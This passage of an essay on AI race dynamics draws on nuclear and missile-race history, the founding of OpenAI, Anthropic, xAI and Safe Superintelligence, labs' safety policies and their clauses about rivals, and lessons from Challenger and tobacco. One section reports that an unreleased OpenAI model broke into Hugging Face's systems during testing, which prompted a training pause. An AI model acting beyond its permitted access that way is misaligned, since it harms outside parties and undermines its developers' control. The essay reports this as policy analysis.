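The same scientists also had to consider a danger that would have made winning the race worse than losing it. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air and spread the reaction around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Hans Bethe didn't believe it "from the first minute" and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

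A fusion fire can spread through the air only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation carries it away. Teller and two colleagues studied this in a secret 1946 report, and Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes its conclusion that the losses always exceed the gains. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the lowest ratio of losses to gains as about 1.6. But that ratio was for temperatures that no bomb then planned could have produced, and the calculation deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen would react.

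Katzke and Futerman quote Compton as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. Bethe held that the calculation had shown ignition to be impossible, not merely unlikely, so the figure may come from a misunderstanding. But Compton's preference for Nazi rule over that risk is clear enough, and it implies that he would have stopped even if Germany had continued.

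Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That is more than 30,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and other researchers' figures are far lower. The physicists could settle their question with a calculation because they understood the energy losses well. Nobody can do the same for AI, so each developer can believe its own risk is acceptable.

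### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many of these missiles the Soviet Union would build, and they lowered their estimates as their information improved.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
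| **August 1958** | Could reach 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962 |
| **June 1961** | 50 to 100 in place |
| **September 1961** | 10 to 25 in place |
| **Actual number in 1961** | About 4 |

The 1958 figure was an estimate of what the Soviet Union could build if it tried, but politicians and journalists soon treated it as a forecast. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap" in 1960, and Nikita Khrushchev helped him by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Khrushchev was bluffing to hide his weakness, but the bluff was convincing enough to backfire.

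Interests also affected the estimates. Air Force intelligence gave higher numbers than the CIA, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. The Air Force would operate most of the missiles the United States built in reply. Its analysts may have believed their own numbers, because people often find their organization's fears convincing. Photographs from the new Corona spy satellites settled the argument in 1961.

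The missile gap favored the United States, which by October 1961 had dozens of intercontinental missiles and another 96 on submarines. It still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a 1967 speech Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning. He added that the Soviet buildup then under way was partly a reaction to the American one. By 1972 the race that Americans had wrongly believed in was real, and the Soviet Union had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles, more than the United States.

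McNamara's account slightly oversimplifies what happened. Domestic politics sustained the buildup after the false belief that started it had collapsed. He and Kennedy knew by the autumn of 1961 that the missile gap didn't exist, and they settled on 1,000 Minutemen afterward. The Air Force had wanted more, and McNamara doubted that Congress would accept fewer.

### Who made missiles accurate

*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, examines missile accuracy in the same competition. The first American intercontinental missiles typically missed by a mile or more, while the MX missile of 1986 typically landed within about a hundred meters of its target. Drawing on interviews with the people who designed the guidance systems, MacKenzie argues that missiles became accurate because particular institutions wanted accuracy, made the case for it and paid for it. In his account,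 accuracy was not the natural result of improving technology or of each superpower forcing the other to keep up.

The central technology was inertial guidance, in which a missile calculates its position by measuring its own acceleration, without any outside signal. In the 1940s some physicists doubted that this could ever work well. Charles Stark Draper, an engineer at MIT, believed it could, built a laboratory around it and persuaded the military to fund it. The Air Force wanted accuracy because it hoped to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. The Navy at first put less weight on accuracy because it designed its Polaris submarine missiles to survive an attack and retaliate against cities, which are large targets. It moved toward great accuracy only later.

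Airliners also used inertial navigation, but there the technology took a different path. Once it was accurate enough to cross an ocean, airlines wanted it to be cheaper and more reliable rather than more accurate, so its accuracy stopped improving much.

MacKenzie attributes the steady improvement in missile accuracy partly to engineers and officials expecting it to continue. They therefore funded the work that made missiles more accurate, and feared that their rivals were doing the same. Expectations play a similar part in AI, where investors pay for larger data centers because they expect larger models to be better. But a trend that institutions created can still be hard to stop. Only a few government customers paid for missile accuracy, whereas businesses and consumers also pay for better AI, so demand would fall only partly if the US government no longer wanted it.

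### What American and Chinese officials intend

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI at Cambridge, applied this worry to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They separated the dangers of talking about a race from those of running one and of somebody winning. Talking about a race can start one, and even if nobody is racing yet, it can do harm by making cutting corners look necessary and researchers in other countries look like enemies.

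American officials now routinely talk this way. The government's July 2025 plan for AI has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in the same week that senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly warning about the pace of development. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

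Bessent's two claims belong to different arguments. China's refusal to pause is a reason to race only if its agreement would be a reason to stop, as in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would race even if it knew that China had paused. Bessent's second claim makes losing so bad that hardly any level of confidence in China would be enough to justify stopping. A government that accepts this claim will probably race whatever it learns about China's willingness to pause.

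The first claim is testable. Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote ÓhÉigeartaigh's more recent conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through the economy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that Chinese developers often publish the weights of their best models, which companies in a real race between states would be unlikely to do.

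Some evidence points the other way. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. Roussel and colleagues describe how an American think tank that opposed a moratorium cited Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Publishing weights can also be a way to compete, since it wins users and weakens rivals that charge for access. And a secret state project would leave little trace in public documents.

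The sources that cast doubt on the claim that China is racing to superintelligence are also less independent than they look. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote one of these papers and helped Rendall write the other, and both papers rely on ÓhÉigeartaigh. Still, nobody in this dispute has produced good public evidence that the Chinese government has made it a national goal to reach superintelligence first.

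That doesn't show that China would pause. Chinese companies are working hard to catch up, and a government that isn't sprinting for superintelligence may still choose not to hold its companies back. Bessent could therefore be right about a pause even if the wider story of a race is wrong. Nearly all the evidence is about what China is doing now rather than how it would respond to a serious American offer.

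American conduct is mixed as well. The government talks about winning, but it has loosened its export controls enough to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the government hasn't consistently adopted a racing posture. Taken alone, American speeches would still give officials in Beijing much stronger evidence of a race than Chinese speeches would give officials in Washington.

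### A race that exists and a race made by expecting it

Expectations can create a race between two sides that would both stop if they trusted each other. This differs from a race in which at least one side would keep going even if it were sure that the other had stopped. In the assurance game at the start of this section, suppose each country is 60% sure that the other will hold back, so both do. Then a minister in one country gives a speech about winning, and the other country's confidence drops to 45%, so it starts to race. The first country sees this, concludes that it was right to be suspicious, and races too, even though neither country's payoffs have changed.

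Once both sides are racing, the two kinds of race look the same, because each government can point to the other's data centers as proof that it had no choice. The better evidence is what a rival did before it felt threatened, such as Germany's decision in 1942 or the handful of missiles the Soviet Union had built by 1961. In both cases many Americans assumed the worst, and better intelligence about the rival would have corrected them.

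These cases don't prove that rivals are usually harmless. The Soviet Union, helped by spies at Los Alamos, tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, several years before many American officials expected it to. Underestimating a rival is also a mistake, and this example supports the people who fear China most.

The race among American companies may differ from the one between countries. The companies can watch each other's releases, hire each other's staff and read each other's research, so they are less likely to be wrong about whether their rivals are racing. But they may be wrong about whether those rivals would stop if given the chance. At Davos, Amodei was confident that he and Hassabis could work it out, as a player in an assurance game would be about a rival he trusts, but neither man has yet tested this by stopping first.

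## How fear of other developers produced more AI companies

AI has so many competitors partly because people who feared the technology kept deciding to build it themselves. Distrust of Hassabis and of Google, which had bought his company, helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and people who later left OpenAI founded Anthropic. A decade after OpenAI's founding, Amodei spoke of Hassabis at Davos as a rival he could work with.

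### DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few researchers took human-level AI seriously. Legg both expected and feared it, and in a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee how their work was used. DeepMind had no leader to catch up with, so its founding added little competition. The sale mattered more, because it joined the leading research group to a company that could pay for almost anything the group wanted to try.

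*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails in which OpenAI's founders discussed DeepMind. They became public after one of the founders, Elon Musk, sued Sam Altman and the company. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also had a letter about regulation, but planned to hold it back until the project was under way.

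A well-funded new project would make AI more likely unless AI was already inevitable, in which case the project would change only who built it and when. Altman gave no argument for inevitability in the email, and Musk replied only that the proposal was "probably worth a conversation".

Musk's main fear was that one company would end up with all the power. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A month later Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, argued in a draft reply to a journalist that many AI agents of similar ability could keep a bad one in check. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, but the model leaves out the danger OpenAI's founders cared about most, which was a single winner with too much power.

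Nobody knew how close DeepMind was to building AI. Musk guessed that its chance of building what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". Sutskever was closer to the truth. American planners followed the same rule as Musk during the missile gap, and it is harmful in both cases because a side that overestimates its rivals will race harder than it needs to, which gives the rivals a reason to race too.

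OpenAI's launch on December 11, 2015, immediately affected the market for researchers. That day, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". According to Brockman, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the next day. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending".

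Musk's draft of the launch announcement, which he emailed to Altman in December 2015, described OpenAI as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune (2024), which also quotes Musk as later saying, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could pay investors a return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

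OpenAI's openness was also less permanent than it looked. In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger, and linked to an essay on Scott Alexander's blog. In a reply that Musk answered with "Yup", Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favored sharing everything in the short term because it helped with recruitment.

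OpenAI's founders also came to distrust each other. Tom's Hardware describes Musk's fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". In September 2017, during talks about a for-profit structure, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared this fear, but that the control he wanted could make him the dictator instead. Musk left OpenAI's board the following February.

### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

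Amodei led research at OpenAI until late 2020, when he left with several colleagues. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei wrote in 2026 that they believed a company that built AI carefully could make other companies' models safer as well as its own, and so leave the world at less risk than if the company had never existed. Because he wrote this years later, it is weaker evidence of what the founders thought at the time than OpenAI's emails are.

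Anthropic's founders knew how much computing power mattered to AI progress, which OpenAI's founders had not known. In 2016 Sutskever thought that large computing clusters helped but mattered less than ideas. By 2020 Amodei and others at OpenAI had shown that language models improved predictably with more data and computing power, and had built GPT-3, a much larger model than its predecessors. Their result implied that staying at the frontier would cost billions. Anthropic eventually raised much of that money from Amazon and from Google, the company that OpenAI's founders had set out to beat.

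In March 2023 Musk incorporated another AI company, xAI. The same month, he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4. The two actions are consistent if he wanted a pause but didn't expect to get one. He said he distrusted OpenAI and Google, and argued that an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans because it would find them interesting. By late 2024 xAI had a cluster of about 100,000 advanced chips in Memphis, which gave its rivals another reason to build larger ones.

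Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, some months after joining the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to release no product before superintelligence, so that their work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They also intended to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Within three months they had raised $1 billion. Even without products, the company competes with other developers for researchers, chips and investors, and its rivals have to guess what it is building.

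### How a cautious founder becomes a rival

OpenAI and the companies after it followed much the same path. A founder distrusts the leading developer and believes that someone will build the technology anyway, so he starts a company he expects to be more careful. To have influence, the company needs models at or near the frontier. Those models cost more than donors will give, so it turns to investors and large technology companies, who expect results. It then takes customers and staff from the company it was founded to restrain, and that company has to respond. The next person who worries about AI now has one more developer to distrust and may start another company for the same reasons.

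Anthropic's founders thought that a safety company had to be near the frontier because some dangers appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. Amodei also sees an advantage in being first, because the leading company "can pull others upward with more force", but he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Each founder's reasoning can be sound while the combined result is bad. Even if a founder is right that his company will be more careful than the leader, he makes the race closer, and in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that knows its lead has shrunk takes fewer precautions. He may also be wrong about how careful his company will be, since founders usually judge their own companies at least as trustworthy as their competitors.

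The same people were involved in several of these companies, so the companies are not independent examples of the pattern. Musk helped found two of them, Sutskever helped found two, and Amodei worked at one before starting another. The pattern may therefore reflect the beliefs of a small circle, in which many people thought AI was both inevitable and dangerous, as much as what anyone in their position would have done. Ordinary commercial ambition explains a good deal of the competition in AI that fear of other developers does not. Facebook, for example, was also investing heavily in AI, although Mark Zuckerberg had dismissed Musk's fears as "hysterical".

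### The race to the top

Polborn's model suggested that, besides taking part, a careful developer has to find safer methods or win over its most reckless rival. Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", depends on doing both.

Amodei says that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and that its risk reports help the public judge the industry. He says responsible practices also attract talented people, which pushes other companies to match those practices. When recruits join because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers. In his September essay, Amodei describes the aim as getting companies to compete on safety. The recruiting advantage is a selective incentive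 in Olson's sense, because it goes to the company that takes the precaution.

The best-documented example is the safety policy that Anthropic published in September 2023, which set out the precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar document, its first Preparedness Framework, that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging both. It adds that some companies have installed filters against biological weapons similar to its own, and that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, also describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for those laws.

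The timing doesn't prove that the others copied Anthropic. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) credited the framework to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and cited emerging government proposals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could read the same proposals, and the British government asked leading developers for their safety policies that autumn. Anthropic probably sped up the spread of these policies, but it didn't necessarily cause all of them.

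Only some practices will spread this way. Recruits can see whether a company has published a policy more easily than whether it has skipped a test. A rival can match a published document or a filter without losing much time, but it might lose the lead by matching a six-month delay. Anthropic says the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 came at "reasonable costs", but warns that the next ones may not.

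### The case that each entrant added speed

Critics of these companies argue that they sped up the technology they were supposed to make safe. The release of ChatGPT is their strongest example. Altman had wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, but one effect of OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 was that Google hurried. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had not given the general public access to it. Within ten weeks of the launch, it announced a competing chatbot, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

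Anthropic showed more restraint at that point. It had trained a version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, but this didn't prevent the rush, because OpenAI released a chatbot anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The company was founded to be careful, and by 2026 Amodei was writing about its "commercial lead", so other developers now have to catch up with it.

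Amodei can answer that a careful leader is better than a careless one, and that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead when its mission required it. Critics can accept both points and still object that a strong third competitor made the other two move faster. In Gan's model, a lab with several close rivals may not slow them at all by slowing down itself, so a company that sped up its rivals by entering a close race can't easily undo that effect later.

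### Anthropic's promise to pause

The companies' written safety policies show how expecting others to keep going affects a company's promise of restraint. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Higher levels required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, if it could build a model before it could meet the safety requirements for it, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

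In a footnote to that first version, Anthropic wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its stated reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

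The next revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect that October and kept the main promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic weakened some of the supporting promises the following spring. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below. In May, the month it first activated its level 3 protections, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that level 3 security had to stop. It said that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the dangers in question, and it did not mention competitors in either change.

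Anthropic had already changed its position on competitors in the October 2024 version. In 2023 it had accepted a reckless rival as a reason to relax its precautions only if the world was close to catastrophe, but now a reckless rival could be reason enough. In a new footnote, which it kept in the version of May 14, 2025, Anthropic wrote that if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would then be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

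### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI added a similar clause six months after Anthropic did. Under section 4.3 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

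OpenAI's requirement to stay more careful than its rival prevents one kind of downward spiral. If two developers both followed this rule, neither could use the other as a reason to lower its safeguards, since each would have to remain the more careful of the two. But a third developer with no such rule could lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level, and so, like Polborn's most reckless player, it would set the standard for the rest.

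Both companies rely on marginal risk, the danger that one developer adds to what others have already created. Whether it is small depends on the kind of danger. If four unprotected models will already help somebody build a weapon, a fifth adds little. Loss of control is different if each company's model can fail for its own reasons, and other developers' recklessness is then a poor excuse for adding to the risk. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the fifth raises the combined risk from 18.5% to 22.6%, nearly as much as the 5 percentage points it would add if the others didn't exist.

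### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic removed the general promise to pause on February 24, 2026, when it replaced the policy with version 3.0. In the new version, Anthropic separated what it planned to do regardless of other companies from what it recommended for the whole industry, and it would not commit to following the recommendations alone. According to PC Gamer, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that "we didn't really feel" that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

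The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the promise because of what it expected competitors to do.

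Anthropic gave reasons besides competition in its post explaining the rewrite. It admitted that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It also complained that governments had moved slowly, and cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security "currently not possible" for a company to reach. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

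These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic could have met the old requirements, but weaker reasons for dropping the pause, which was meant for exactly that situation. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred the new flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them. A company that expects commercial pressure has the same reason to bind itself in advance.

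A promise that a company can rewrite also does less to slow its rivals. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a commitment to safety makes competitors slow down only if they find it convincing. Anthropic's competitors knew from the start that its board could change the policy, and the rewrite showed them that the board was willing to do so.

#### What Anthropic still promises

Three of the remaining commitments depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

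- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
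- If one competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

This is close to how a player in an assurance game should behave, and the first commitment resembles the leader's behavior in *Racing to the Precipice*. But none of the three commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, the situation that most worries people about AI competition. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and it made this explicit in April 2026 after readers questioned the wording.

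The new policy is stricter in some respects. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and admit when those risks are high, even if its own contribution is small. When marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to represent the public interest. Outsiders can therefore learn more about the danger than under the old policy, but Anthropic has promised less about what it will do in response.

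### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Companies don't always use the freedom they have reserved. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found early signs that another model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" level for hacking ability. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It estimated that new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

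OpenAI made this two-week delay without waiting for its competitors, and it did not invoke its clause about rivals. Its framework already required safeguards during the development of "Critical" systems, so the written rules may have helped, but OpenAI also had other reasons to stop because its model had just attacked an outside business. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. The delay was short, but it is evidence that a leading developer can slow down somewhat on its own. Proposals for the whole industry to slow down followed in the autumn.

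### What nobody can know about the alternative

Amodei believes that Anthropic has made AI safer, and his critics believe the opposite. Both claims depend on what would have happened without the company, which nobody can observe. Without OpenAI, Google might have kept its chatbot in the laboratory for years. But Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, so some other company might have built a popular chatbot soon afterward. Facebook was already bidding for researchers when OpenAI began. Brockman's notes from February 2016 mention a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory.

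It is just as hard to know where investors would have put their money if Anthropic and xAI hadn't existed. Some of the billions those companies raised would have gone to other AI companies, and some would have gone outside the field. Each new company also changed what the others worked on, so adding up their separate effects doesn't give the total.

Whether a company did more harm than good depends on how much preparation time was lost, how much that time would have reduced the risk, and how much the company reduced the risk in other ways. As an illustration with numbers nobody has measured, suppose the risk of a disaster is 20%, and each extra year of preparation would lower it by 4 percentage points. A company that brings dangerous AI forward by six months adds 2 points, so it has to remove more than 2 points through better methods and influence to make the world safer overall. If it brings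 AI forward by one month, it has to remove more than a third of a point.

Records from inside the companies could narrow the range. The emails show that OpenAI raised salaries within a day because of the threat of counteroffers from DeepMind. Similar records of how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose their release dates and the size of their training runs would show how often a competitor's move changed their plans, and by how many months.

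## How to tell a bad actor from a bad incentive

Internal records have settled arguments like this before. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, most people blamed managers who had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Documents from NASA, the American space agency, later pointed to engineers and managers who had gradually grown used to a danger. In the tobacco industry, documents showed that companies had deliberately deceived the public about a harm they understood. Four questions help to tell such cases apart:

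1. Would other people in the same position have done the same? This is the substitution test. Organizations run a rough version of it when they replace people, and if successors keep making the same decision, the position probably matters more than the person. That wouldn't make the decision right.
2. Do organizations under the same pressure behave alike? If they differ, the pressure left them some choice. If they behave alike, pressure may be the reason, but they may also have copied each other or secretly agreed on what to do.
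3. Did those responsible know of the harm and hide it? Hiding a danger rules out an honest mistake. It doesn't rule out pressure, because people often hide things that would cost them business.
4. Did they help to write or preserve the rules that they say constrain them? A company that fights a rule binding all its rivals can't then blame those rivals for the rule's absence. It may still have honest objections to that rule, so it matters what it supported instead.

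### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. All seven astronauts died. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching in the unusually cold weather. In the widely accepted account, NASA's managers overruled them to keep to the schedule, because the underfunded shuttle program needed income from launching commercial satellites. The managers had also supposedly broken rules about reporting safety concerns to their superiors.

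In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998) describes the "amoral calculator" model, in which people weigh the costs and benefits and knowingly do wrong. She tested it against more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, reconstructing every decision about the space shuttle's boosters from 1977 until the Challenger launch. She found that the actions the presidential commission had called rule violations conformed to NASA's rules. Pressure to keep to the schedule had shaped the thinking of both engineers and managers for years before the launch.

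The boosters had often come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, the engineers first treated the damage as a sign of increased risk. Then they looked for a local cause, fixed it, ran tests and classified the risk as acceptable. The next flights usually came back undamaged, which seemed to prove them right. When damage appeared again, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. People higher up didn't notice the trend, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they depended on what the booster team told them.

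On the night before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. The contractor's engineers had rushed their charts, and NASA managers found errors in them and challenged them harshly. The contractor's executives then left the line, overruled the engineers and came back recommending a launch. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at those sites expected the launch to be called off. All but one of the engineers expected more damage but no catastrophe, and the one who feared a catastrophe didn't say so.

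After the accident, two investigators who weren't engineers plotted temperature against booster damage for every launch and found a clear link. The engineers had the data all along, but nobody had thought to make that chart. People can't hide a danger they don't know about, so Vaughan's evidence counts strongly against concealment.

NASA later came close to running the substitution test. In 2003, foam broke off the shuttle Columbia during launch and damaged its wing, and seven more astronauts died during reentry. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Many of the managers were new in the seventeen years since Challenger, but much the same thing happened. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* calls Vaughan's work prescient.

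The reversal by the contractor's executives is harder to attribute to structure. Vaughan shows why the engineers' case looked weak to them, but another executive might have let the advice stand. NASA's leaders in the 1970s had also helped create the schedule pressure that the people on the telephone inherited. They had won over Congress by presenting the shuttle as a reusable "space bus" that would largely pay for itself.

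Challenger may be fairly typical. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. She accepts that some business scandals fit the amoral calculator better, such as Ford's decision to keep producing the Pinto after comparing the cost of a redesign with the value it put on the lives a redesign would save.

### The tobacco companies

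In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The US government sued the major cigarette makers and their trade organizations in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in 2006 in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. She found that they had covered up the dangers of smoking and marketed cigarettes to children for decades, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Philip Morris told the Los Angeles Times, in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, that neither the law nor the evidence supported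 the ruling. An appeals court upheld part of the ruling, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear either side's appeal, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*.

Evidence of concealment settles the tobacco case, but the substitution and comparison tests could easily have misled an observer. Several companies behaved alike for decades under a succession of executives, which suggests that the market would have punished any company that told the truth. It probably would have, since a company that admitted the danger alone would have invited lawsuits and lost customers. But Kessler also found that the companies had conspired to mislead their customers, so they had overcome their own collective-action problem. Similar behavior therefore does not show that competition left companies no choice.

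Proof of deception does not mean that different executives would have behaved better. Most of the people who ran these companies in 1994 had not run them in 1963. The executives acted wrongly and their positions rewarded them for it, so the bad-actor and bad-incentive explanations are both true.

### How much AI developers differ

The most detailed comparison of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. Scores ran from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral, a French company, on a scale where an A is worth 4. The fairest comparison is among the five developers with American owners, because they face the same government and compete for much the same staff and money.

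| | Overall | Information sharing | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | B+ | B | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C | B- | C | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | B- | C- | D |
| **Meta** | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| **xAI** | F | D | F | F |

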